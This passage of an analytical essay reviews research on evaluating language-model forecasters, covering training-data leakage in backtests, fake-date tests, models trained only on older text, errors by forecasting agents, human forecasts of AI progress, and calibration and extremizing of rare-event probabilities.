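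Turning points may be the hardest events to backtest because people write so much about them. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no other information. On questions that resolved by the end of 2024, the four Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded subjects as on obscure ones. On questions that resolved after June 2025, they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This is consistent with models remembering famous outcomes. But Qwen2.5 32B showed the same reversal, and according to the paper, both groups of questions came after its training data ended, so some of the effect may come from the questions themselves.

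### Telling a model to forget

A common workaround is to instruct the model to ignore everything it learned after some date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably read the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after all the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

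Leakage may not explain all of the remaining 52%. The first group of questions resolved by spring 2024 and the second in 2025 or later, so even a model with no information from after 2022 would probably do worse on the second group. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions from after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's lead in late 2024 therefore probably came from outcomes included in its training data.

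The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. Knowledge of a financial crisis would presumably be even harder to suppress.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, a slightly higher share than among the other models. Yet the gap between the two groups of questions was larger for the reasoning models (0.097 versus 0.067).

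### The fake-date tests

Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a test that needs no recent events. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), they give a model the same economic figures twice and change only the date. One prompt is dated November 15, 2008, and lists a Federal Reserve interest rate of 1% and, over the past year, economic growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. The other has the same figures but is dated February 2030. Both prompts include an instruction not to use any knowledge from after November 2005, apart from the figures. A model that follows this instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases, since nothing it may use distinguishes 2008 from 2030.

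Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 quarters, from May 2005 to February 2025. They ran each prompt 100 times and asked for interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. They then compared the two sets of forecasts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F_real(x) − F_fake(x)|

F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two distributions. To see how big a gap chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the forecasts between the two dates 10,000 times. They also corrected for testing 80 quarters, since a few would differ by luck. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed on all three variables.

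The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures from November 2008, all three models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the prompt gave the real date than when it said 2030. They mostly interpreted the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, but emphasized inflation risks more under the 2030 date. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress of the forbidden years. DeepSeek's explanations usually looked like ordinary economics. For example, it argued that such a low interest rate pointed to a weak economy in 2008, but it didn't draw that conclusion from the same rate when the prompt said 2030.

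The test bans three years of news that a forecaster at the time would have had. A real forecaster in November 2008 knew that Lehman Brothers had collapsed two months earlier and was right to take it into account. A model can fail the test by doing the same, so failure proves that it disobeyed the ban but not that it knew the future. The models also failed a second version, in which the ban starts on the forecast date itself. But in that version they could legitimately use the Lehman collapse when the date was 2008 and had no equivalent news when it was 2030, so this failure doesn't prove that they knew the future either.

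Some individual answers show clearer signs of hindsight. When asked for an inflation forecast as of August 15, 2008, Qwen3 referred to the plunge in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, though oil had only just started to fall by that date.

The models might also respond to dates for some unrelated reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date between 2025 and 2035. This usually shifted the forecasts much less than switching from the real date to a fake one had, except for Qwen3's forecasts from early 2025 figures. A backtest of 2008 or 2020 that relies on telling the model to forget is therefore close to worthless, because a model that recognizes the year can seem to have foreseen the recession.

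### Leaks through questions and searches

Testing only on events after a model's training data ends avoids most of this, though the published cutoff dates are approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month after the official cutoff. The model then gave the correct day of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though it could have guessed the day from earlier reports.

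The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a backtest in 2026 includes the question "Will this country default on its debt before 2036?" The researchers can score it only if the country has already defaulted, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2036. A model can therefore infer the default from the question's inclusion, without any insight into the country's finances. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way. This flaw is particularly misleading for turning points because it rewards a model for predicting dramatic events.

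Searches can leak later information even when every article predates the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything published after late 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The search engine's ranking of old pages about the city apparently reflected what people came to care about because of the pandemic. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leakage as a reason to distrust papers that use backtests to claim parity with superforecasters.

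### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

A cleaner design is to train a model only on text from before the event. Financial economists have built families of such models, with a new one for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what models can forecast without leakage. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to build investment portfolios from news. These portfolios performed nearly as well as those from models trained on later text. The later text therefore added little in that task, but a portfolio can earn good average returns even if its model misses every crash.

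Other researchers have gone back much further. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller one, TypewriterLM, from text that ends in 1913. Both teams measured how much later events surprised the models:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

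P is the probability the model assigns to the exact words describing the event. If an 80-byte description has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte instead of 1.0, the total rises by 16 bits, so P is about 65,000 times lower.

Across nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, Talkie's surprise was higher for events after 1930, rising most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s and then leveling off. Luo and colleagues tested historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and found that surprise started to rise around each model's cutoff. Surprise stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model that had presumably been trained on text about all the events.

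These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but they don't show whether the models could foresee anything. For a model with a 1930 cutoff, surprise at a sentence about the moon landing would come partly from the astronauts' names. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, gives another reason for caution. On histories that run past 1840, surprise also rose for models of older text without that cutoff, including one whose training data contained the test work.

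A better test of foresight would compare two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "In 1939 Europe was at war" and "In 1939 Europe was at peace". If the total surprise were 3 bits higher for the first sentence, the model would assign peace eight times the probability of war. Luo and colleagues leave such retrospective forecasting to future work.

The evidence for now is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers described a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A model that copied the consensus of its time might well give such answers. But a single reply doesn't show what probability the model would assign to a war, and modern models helped train talkie to hold a conversation, which may have influenced its answers.

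Some later information also got through the filters. Talkie picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library data dated some journals by their first issue. Such leaks were rare. Under a strict test, no historical model correctly recalled more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But Talkie also recalled only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM only 6.2%. The historical models are still too weak to stand in for the systems people now use for forecasting.

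### Forecasting from a frozen copy of the web

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tests current models on recent events using saved web pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes its BTF-2 benchmark, which contains 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. For each question, agents can search about 10,000 saved pages but not the live web. The benchmark still requires models whose training data ends before the events. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on data up to January 2026, and its training data seemed to include some of the answers.

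The best agent built on a single model used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a Brier score of 0.131. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts. Some had the worst scores overall, and others were the furthest behind a more accurate system that FutureSearch had built. The second group partly guards against hindsight, because the other system did better without knowing the outcome. The experts judged that most of the 130 were good forecasts that turned out badly. They found significant reasoning errors in 24, and FutureSearch kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run.

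One kind of error was relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. Another was working out a very good forecast and then replacing it with a more conservative one. The table lists individual cases from the paper and from two of the company's blog posts.

| Question, asked in October 2025 | Opus 4.6's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will the EU amend its Iran nuclear sanctions again this year? | 95% | No |
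| Will Argentina's peso fall at least 8% by the end of the year? | 85% | No, it fell about 5% |
| Will New York's mayoral election reach 1.3 million ballots? | 25% | Yes, 2.2 million |
| Will the US carry out an air or drone strike in Venezuela? | 15% | Yes |
| Will inspectors visit any Iranian nuclear site except Bushehr? | 7% | Yes |
| Will Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks? | 3% | Yes |
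| Will Nigerian university staff strike for at least a week? | 72% | No |

### When a pattern stops

The first three cases come from FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*. The EU had amended its sanctions in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment by the end of December, then gave 95% again in a second run. But the next amendment didn't come until March 2026. The September package was a major overhaul tied to a mid-October deadline, and after that the EU had little reason to act.

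The agent had found all of this. It noted that the September package might reduce the need for further action, but then dismissed the possibility of a pause because it "contradicts established patterns". The pattern didn't clearly justify 95% in any case. Four amendments in nine and a half months is an average of about one every ten or eleven weeks. If they came at random, the chance of at least one in the remaining eleven weeks would be about 65%, so the agent could reach 95% only by assuming that the four dates reflected a regular schedule.

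In Argentina, the peso had lost 6.5% in five days and was only 1.5 points short of the threshold. The agent assumed the fall would continue and gave an 85% chance of reaching the threshold, although it had noted that the government was ahead in a midterm election six days away. The government won, and the peso rose by about 10% the next day. FutureSearch argues that the agent should have expected this because markets usually welcome such a result, but that is partly hindsight. If traders had been sure of the result, they would already have bought pesos, so a 10% jump suggests that it surprised them too. Still, the election could have moved the currency sharply in either direction, which was a good reason not to be 85% sure.

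No New York mayoral election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001. The agent gave too much weight to those turnout figures, which came from uncompetitive races. In 2025, an independent candidate was courting voters who couldn't vote in the party primary, and primary turnout had already matched that of recent general elections.

The agent predicted too little change in the New York case and too much in the peso case, where it mistook a few days of panic for a lasting trend. FutureSearch doesn't describe the agent as copying a crowd forecast in any of the three cases, so they aren't evidence of herding. They look more like the hyperinflation tests, where models identified a crisis but still followed the trend.

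### Picturing only the extreme version

All the examples in FutureSearch's companion post, *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, are forecasts that were too low, although the title suggests that agents expect disasters too readily. The agent imagined the most extreme version of an event, correctly explained why that version was unlikely, and then used that low probability as its forecast for the whole question.

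For Venezuela, it listed air defenses, opposition in Congress and a shortage of troops for an invasion. These were obstacles to a major attack, but the actual attack was a CIA drone strike on an empty dock. Suppose the chance of a major attack was 3%, of a limited air campaign 5%, and of only a single covert strike 12%. The right answer to the question would be 20%, but a forecaster who considered only a major attack would say 3%.

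The error was similar for Israel and Lebanon. The agent treated the question as being about formal peace talks between countries without diplomatic relations, but a meeting of civilian representatives at a UN base was enough to count. The mistake on Iran was different. The agent missed that inspectors had already been visiting undamaged sites since late August.

Liptay and colleagues do describe a case in which an agent gave too high a probability to a dramatic outcome. A union of Nigerian university staff had begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. The agent gave 72% to a qualifying strike, and 75% in a second run, largely because the union's president had said there would be no going back. At the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. FutureSearch's better system gave 30% because of progress in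 the negotiations. The union suspended the warning strike within days and signed an agreement in December.

### How often it happens

Cases like these can show how a forecast goes wrong. The agent's notes show that it found the relevant evidence and set it aside, and the repeated runs make a random slip unlikely. But the cases can't show how often this happens, because FutureSearch picked them for having gone wrong. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of 100 events a 95% chance, about five of them won't happen. Someone who looks only at those five will see only patterns that broke, even though the agent's probabilities were right.

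FutureSearch's author reports seeing agents keep following a pattern that had ended more often than the reverse, but the paper doesn't say how many of the 24 errors were of this kind. A proper estimate would start with every question on which a past pattern suggested an answer, including those where the pattern continued. The data for this exist, and the newer benchmark described in Epoch AI's *BTF-3* has 1,907 questions, 392 of them numerical.

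Liptay and colleagues' results hint at what better forecasters do differently. FutureSearch's more accurate system had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6 on the same questions. The researchers had a model rank ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each written forecast. Thinking about how the forecast might fail ranked in the top three in 38% of the better system's forecasts, but in only 10% of Opus's. Considering unlikely shocks did so in 2.9% and 0.7%. However, FutureSearch had designed the structure of the better system's explanations, and that system also averaged several runs and corrected its calibration, so the extra attention to surprises may not be what made it more accurate.

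### Human forecasts of AI progress

Progress in AI is a longer test, because many people have forecast it for years and it has sped up sharply. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July of that year. Both groups also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they didn't expect too little change in every field.

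The pattern has continued since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He includes his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the panel he belonged to. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

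Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. They may have had better information, but they also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whatever the evidence, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look perceptive when it happens.

Todd's explanation of his own errors is useful because it doesn't involve copying anyone. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the old trend implied a score of 20% and the new one 60%, and each was equally likely to continue. A forecast of 40% would minimize the expected squared error, even though it would be wrong either way. A careful forecaster will therefore undershoot at first whenever an acceleration turns out to be real. Years of misses in the same direction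 can't be excused this way, because each new result should have moved the forecasts toward the faster trend. Todd says his forecasts improved after he moved them toward that trend in late 2025.

Not every group was too slow. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Actual |
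|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

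These forecasters were close on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Most of them came from the audience of an AI newsletter, and half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd's panel had a different mix of people and expected much slower progress on FrontierMath, even though it made its forecasts later. So a model had no single consensus about AI to copy, and a forecasting system's answer might depend on which group's writing it found.

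AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20, found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

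### What AI forecasters expected of AI

Todd's scores cover only human forecasts. For AI forecasters, the main public evidence is the 5% chance that Alexander reports of a Millennium Problem being solved in 2026. He attributes this number to top human and AI forecasters together and doesn't name the survey. The AI systems may have reached it independently or found human forecasts and stayed close to them.

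Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. That makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the low forecast, and suggests that forecasters misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

Language model forecasters might have extra trouble predicting AI progress. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, which matters more in a field where the best FrontierMath score can more than double in nine months. The data also includes years of predictions that underestimated the pace of progress. A web search should fix the first problem but could make the second worse if it turns up old forecasts. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think AI progress is a special problem for forecasters.

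Testing these explanations would require asking people and models the same questions about AI on the same day, with some of the models denied web access, and then scoring every answer. The Institute's tournament is a good precedent for collecting the human forecasts, because it fixed its questions in 2022, before anyone could know which forecasts would be wrong.

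## Calibration on rare events and the effect of extremizing

Many forecasting systems adjust a model's probability before reporting it. The usual adjustment, extremizing, moves the probability further from 50%, because models' forecasts, and averages of several forecasts, are often too close to 50%. This improves average accuracy. But a warning of a rare event is usually a low probability, such as a 5% chance of a banking crisis, and extremizing pushes it toward zero.

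### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Models that see a market price tend to make less extreme forecasts than the market. Prophet Arena gives every model the same news and prices, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares the models' forecasts with those prices on a sample of 100 events. Even when the market was nearly certain, most models gave more moderate probabilities. Llama 4 Scout's were especially moderate, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes forecast higher than the market when prices were between 50% and 60%, but it also avoided probabilities near 100%.

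This comparison includes only outcomes that happened, so a more cautious forecast always looks worse. Suppose a market prices 100 outcomes at 97% and 90 of them happen. A model that gave each one a 90% chance would be well calibrated, but on the 90 that happened it would look underconfident compared with the market.

Across all 1,367 events, caution doesn't seem to have hurt the models' calibration. The benchmark groups forecasts with similar probabilities and averages the gap between those probabilities and how often the events happened. This calibration error was between 0.041 and 0.067 for five representative models and 0.069 for the market.

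*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) sorted later forecasts from the same benchmark by their distance from the market price.

| Model | Calibration error | Forecasts within 5 points of the price | Forecasts at least 50 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.011 | 69% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 (base reasoning level) | 0.013 | 59% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.017 | 81% | 2% |
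| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.069 | 46% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.100 | 37% | 19% |

The best-calibrated models mostly stayed close to the market, so they may owe some of their calibration to the prices in their prompts.

Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely disagreed strongly with the market. When their forecasts were 70 to 90 points from the price, the outcome they favored happened only 10.5% of the time. But simulated bets on those outcomes earned a profit of 198%, which implies that the market had priced them at only about 3.5%. The models were right that the price was too low, but a forecast of about 10% would have been much better than their 70% or more. These figures probably come from fewer than a hundred bets. Gu and colleagues put the other ten models into two groups, and both groups lost money on average when they disagreed this strongly.

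In one such case, the market gave a 98% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. Gemini 3 found that only 0.48 inches had fallen by January 23 and that a coming storm would add 0.5 to 0.8 inches. It forecast 22%, and the total stayed below two inches. The market also priced more than three inches as more likely than more than two, which is impossible. The 98% may therefore have been a stale price in a market with few traders.

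Models can make forecasts that are too extreme when they have no market prices or news. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models only the wording and rules of 300 questions from Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 of the events a chance below 10%, averaging 5.4%, and seven of them (19.4%) happened. If each event had a true chance of 5.4%, seven or more would happen less than 1% of the time. Claude's forecasts on another 20 questions averaged 94.6%, but only 70% of those events happened.

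Nel reports much larger errors for the other four models, but those are probably an artifact. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, though only 40% of the events happened. If these numbers were chances of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time. Its separate yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so the numbers were probably its confidence in whichever answer it chose, including "no".

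### How many questions a test needs

A few hundred questions can't show how well a model forecasts events with a probability below 5%. If a forecaster says 2% on each of 100 questions, about two of the events should happen if 2% is correct, and about four if the true chance is 4%. But even when 2% is correct, four or more will happen about one time in seven.

The table shows how many questions with the same forecast a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the forecast is too low. It assumes that the questions are independent and uses the usual 5% significance level.

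| Forecast | True chance is 1.5 times as high | True chance is twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 670 | 185 |
| 2% | 1,750 | 480 |
| 1% | 3,540 | 980 |

Claude gave a forecast below 10% on only 12% of Nel's questions. At that rate, a benchmark would need about 1,500 questions to collect even 185 forecasts that low.

Prophet Arena has 72,136 yes-or-no markets, but the number of independent tests is smaller because there are about 53 markets per event, and the markets within an event often depend on one another. For example, when one team wins the NBA championship, every other team's market resolves "no". About 76% of the events were about sports, and good calibration on long-shot teams is weak evidence of good calibration on banking crises.

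The calibration error can also hide large mistakes about small probabilities. Suppose 90% of a model's forecasts are 1%, and those events happen 3% of the time. The model understates the risk by a factor of three, but the gap is only two percentage points, so it adds 0.018 to the calibration error. Charts with ten equal-width bins also combine forecasts of 0.5% with forecasts of 9%.

### Why averages are too timid

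In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons to extremize an average of several forecasts. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random errors in a forecast near either end mostly push it toward the middle. Forecasters also know different things, and each is rightly cautious about what they don't know. Averaging preserves that caution even though the group knows more than any one member.

Suppose three forecasters start from an even chance, and each has an independent piece of evidence that favors an event by 4 to 1. Each should say 80%, so their average is also 80%. But the combined evidence favors the event by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%.

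The standard correction multiplies the log-odds, written logit(p), by a constant:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p)

In the example, the right value of a is 3, because the log-odds from three independent pieces of evidence are added together. If all three forecasters had read the same report, their agreement would add no evidence and a should be 1. Ville Satopää and colleagues, also in 2014, fitted a correction of this kind to volunteers' forecasts of world events and found that it made the combined forecast more accurate.

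Different language models tend to make similar errors, and repeated runs of one model share even more of them, so this argument alone supports only a small correction to their forecasts.

### What the AIA Forecaster gained

*AIA Forecaster* gives a different reason to extremize a model's forecasts, which is that models hedge toward 50%. A model might forecast 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. The paper suggests that preference feedback is the likely cause but doesn't test this.

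One of its examples of hedging is unconvincing. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record in the 50-meter freestyle on August 20, 2024, given information up to July 21. The record had stood for 14 years, and OpenAI's o3 lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for surprises. But the Paris Olympics fell within that period, so a 3% chance of a new record was hardly too high. The system's correction would cut that chance to about 0.2%.

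The system averages ten forecasts, and a supervising agent replaces the average if further searches make it highly confident in a different number. The system then applies the formula with *a* = √3, or about 1.73. The paper compares several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Average of the probabilities, with a = √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average of the log-odds, with a = √3 | 0.1085 |
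| Constants fitted to the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Constants fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

*Lower is better.*

The fixed correction improved the score by about 6%. Some of this may be due to the supervising agent, because the paper also gives 0.1076 as the complete system's score. The agent alone brought the score to 0.1125, so the correction would have improved it by only about 0.005.

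Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on these questions. The best value of a was 1.72 for them and 2.27 for the AI system, so language models aren't the only forecasters that need a correction.

Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved the most, followed by those between 20% and 40%. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse, because the formula pushes it further in the wrong direction.

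### What happens to a 5% warning

With a at 1.73, extremizing changes a forecast of 80% to 92% and a forecast of 5% to 0.6%. If the true chances are 92% and 5%, this improves the expected Brier score on the first question by 0.0144 and worsens it on the second by only 0.0019. A system could lower seven accurate 5% forecasts to 0.6% for every 80% forecast it corrected, and its average Brier score would still improve slightly. The log score penalizes these errors more heavily, with the expected score on each 5% event falling from −0.20 to −0.26.

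Claude's lowest forecasts on Nel's questions were already too low, and this extremizing correction would have made them worse. They averaged 5.4%, but 19.4% of the events happened. The correction would have lowered that average to about 0.7%.

The formula causes this problem because it treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing. For a rare event, someone who knows nothing should give the base rate. If banking crises happen in 1% of years, a 5% forecast is a warning, based on evidence that favors a crisis by about 5 to 1. A correction that starts from the base rate b makes the warning stronger:

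logit(p′) = logit(b) + a × [logit(p) − logit(b)]

If b is 1% and a is unchanged, the 5% forecast becomes 15%. The table shows how much the starting point matters. Its 12% column matches the frequency of recessions in the 63 countries that An and colleagues studied.

| Original forecast | Extremized from 50% | From a 12% base rate | From a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 15% |
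| 12% | 3.1% | 12% | 48% |
| 30% | 19% | 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% | 99.7% |

*All with a = √3.*

An economist who puts the chance of a recession at 30% when the base rate is 12% is giving a warning. Extremizing usually moves a forecast away from 50%, which would cut this one to 19%. Moving it away from the base rate instead would raise it to 50%.

The second correction can be justified even when it looks drastic. If three forecasters with completely separate evidence each say 5%, and the base rate is 1%, the combined evidence implies a probability of 59%.

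The general form of Platt scaling already allows a different starting point, because it adds a constant c to a × logit(p). Setting c to (1 − a) × logit(b) gives the base-rate formula. *AIA Forecaster* describes the general form, but its fixed correction sets c to zero. Fitting a single c to a whole benchmark would not fully solve the problem, because a banking crisis and a football match would then have the same starting point.

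### When extremizing from a base rate works

The value √3 comes from a 2022 theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. In their model, the person combining the forecasts knows the prior, which is similar to a base rate and is the forecast everyone would make without private evidence. That person averages the forecasts, then multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor. The factor approaches √3 as the number of forecasters grows.

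Their guarantee requires the forecasters' evidence to have diminishing returns, so that each new piece adds less when the others are already known. Without such a condition, an average can be useless. Suppose an event happens exactly when two coins match, and two forecasters each see one coin. Both should say 50%, although together they know the answer for certain. Their average is 50% whether or not the coins match, so no correction to it can recover the answer.

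Neyman and Roughgarden chose the factor to protect against the worst case that meets their condition, so another value may work better for a particular group. They apply it to the probability rather than the log-odds. With a prior of 1% and an average forecast of 5%, their method gives about 7.9% (1 + 1.73 × 4). The AIA system uses the same factor but starts from 50% and applies it to the log-odds, so the support for using it there comes from the ForecastBench scores rather than the theorem.

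Extremizing from a base rate can also exaggerate a false alarm. If the base rate is 1% and ten runs of a model all give 5% because they misread the same article, the correction raises the forecast to 15%. The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is hard to estimate for rare events. With a base rate of 3%, the same 5% forecast rises to only 7%. After a regime change, even a well-measured base rate may be out of date.

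### Finding a minority that is right

Extremizing makes a group's forecast stronger, but it can't identify which members know something the others don't. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that sometimes can. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

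For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. The correct answer is therefore more common than the group predicts, even if most people get the question wrong.

The same reasoning can apply to a recession. Suppose 12% of years bring a recession, and 30% of economists find alarming evidence before a recession, compared with 2% before a normal year. By Bayes' rule, an economist who finds such evidence should put the chance of recession at 67%, and one who doesn't should put it at 9%. The alarmed economists therefore predict a recession and the others predict growth.

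The economists also predict what share of their colleagues will forecast a recession. An alarmed economist should expect 0.67 × 30% + 0.33 × 2%, or about 21%. The others should expect about 4.5%.

| | Economists who forecast a recession | Average prediction of that share | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a recession | 30% | 9.4% | Recession |
| Before a normal year | 2% | 4.8% | Growth |

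A majority vote would predict growth both times. Before the recession, the economists' average probability would be 26%. Extremizing away from 50% would lower it to 14%, while extremizing away from the 12% base rate would raise it to 42%. The surprisingly popular method gets the right answer because it uses the alarmed economists' knowledge that most of their colleagues haven't seen what they have.

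The example assumes that all the economists know how common alarming evidence is in both kinds of year. Real forecasters would have to guess, and for an unprecedented crisis they would have little evidence to base their guess on. Prelec and colleagues mostly tested the method on questions that already had answers, such as state capitals, where guessing what others believe is easier.

Language models pose a further problem, because copies of one model that read the same news have no private evidence. A fair test would give each copy different articles, then ask for its own forecast and its prediction of the other copies' forecasts. If the copies that read the most worrying articles correctly predicted that the others would forecast a lower risk, the method could pick up their warning. Asking about the other copies' forecasts would add little if every copy predicted that they would match its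 own.

### Why capped forecasts did better

Some forecasting bots do the opposite of extremizing and keep their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament. Among the prize winners, bots that capped their forecasts this way tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). Of the top 15 winners, 47% used caps, compared with 29% of the winners in the bottom half.

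This is only a correlation, and people who cap their forecasts may also build better bots in other ways. The survey also covered many other habits, so one or two could have looked helpful by chance. But there is good reason to expect caps to help, because bots sometimes misread a question or rely on old news. Suppose a bot forecasts 0.5%, but 3% of its forecasts are broken like this, and the event happens in 40% of those cases. The true chance is then 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 40%, or about 1.7%, so a minimum of 2% would be more accurate than 0.5%.

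Metaculus also scores forecasts with logarithms, which penalizes such mistakes heavily. A bot that forecasts 0.1% instead of 2% gains 0.019 in log score each time the event doesn't happen and loses 3.0 when it does, so it needs about 156 correct forecasts to make up for one miss. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, under which forecasting 0.1% instead of 2% worsens the score by only 0.04 when the event happens. So the AIA system's correction did well under a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence near zero far less than the one applied to the Metaculus bots.

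Capping and extremizing can both help because they correct different problems. Extremizing adjusts for hedging and for evidence that averaging fails to combine, and it helps most on forecasts of 60% to 80%. A cap protects against broken forecasts and changes only those near 0% or 100%. In two earlier Metaculus tournaments, Platt scaling improved bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, but this fitted correction can move forecasts toward 50% as well as away from it.

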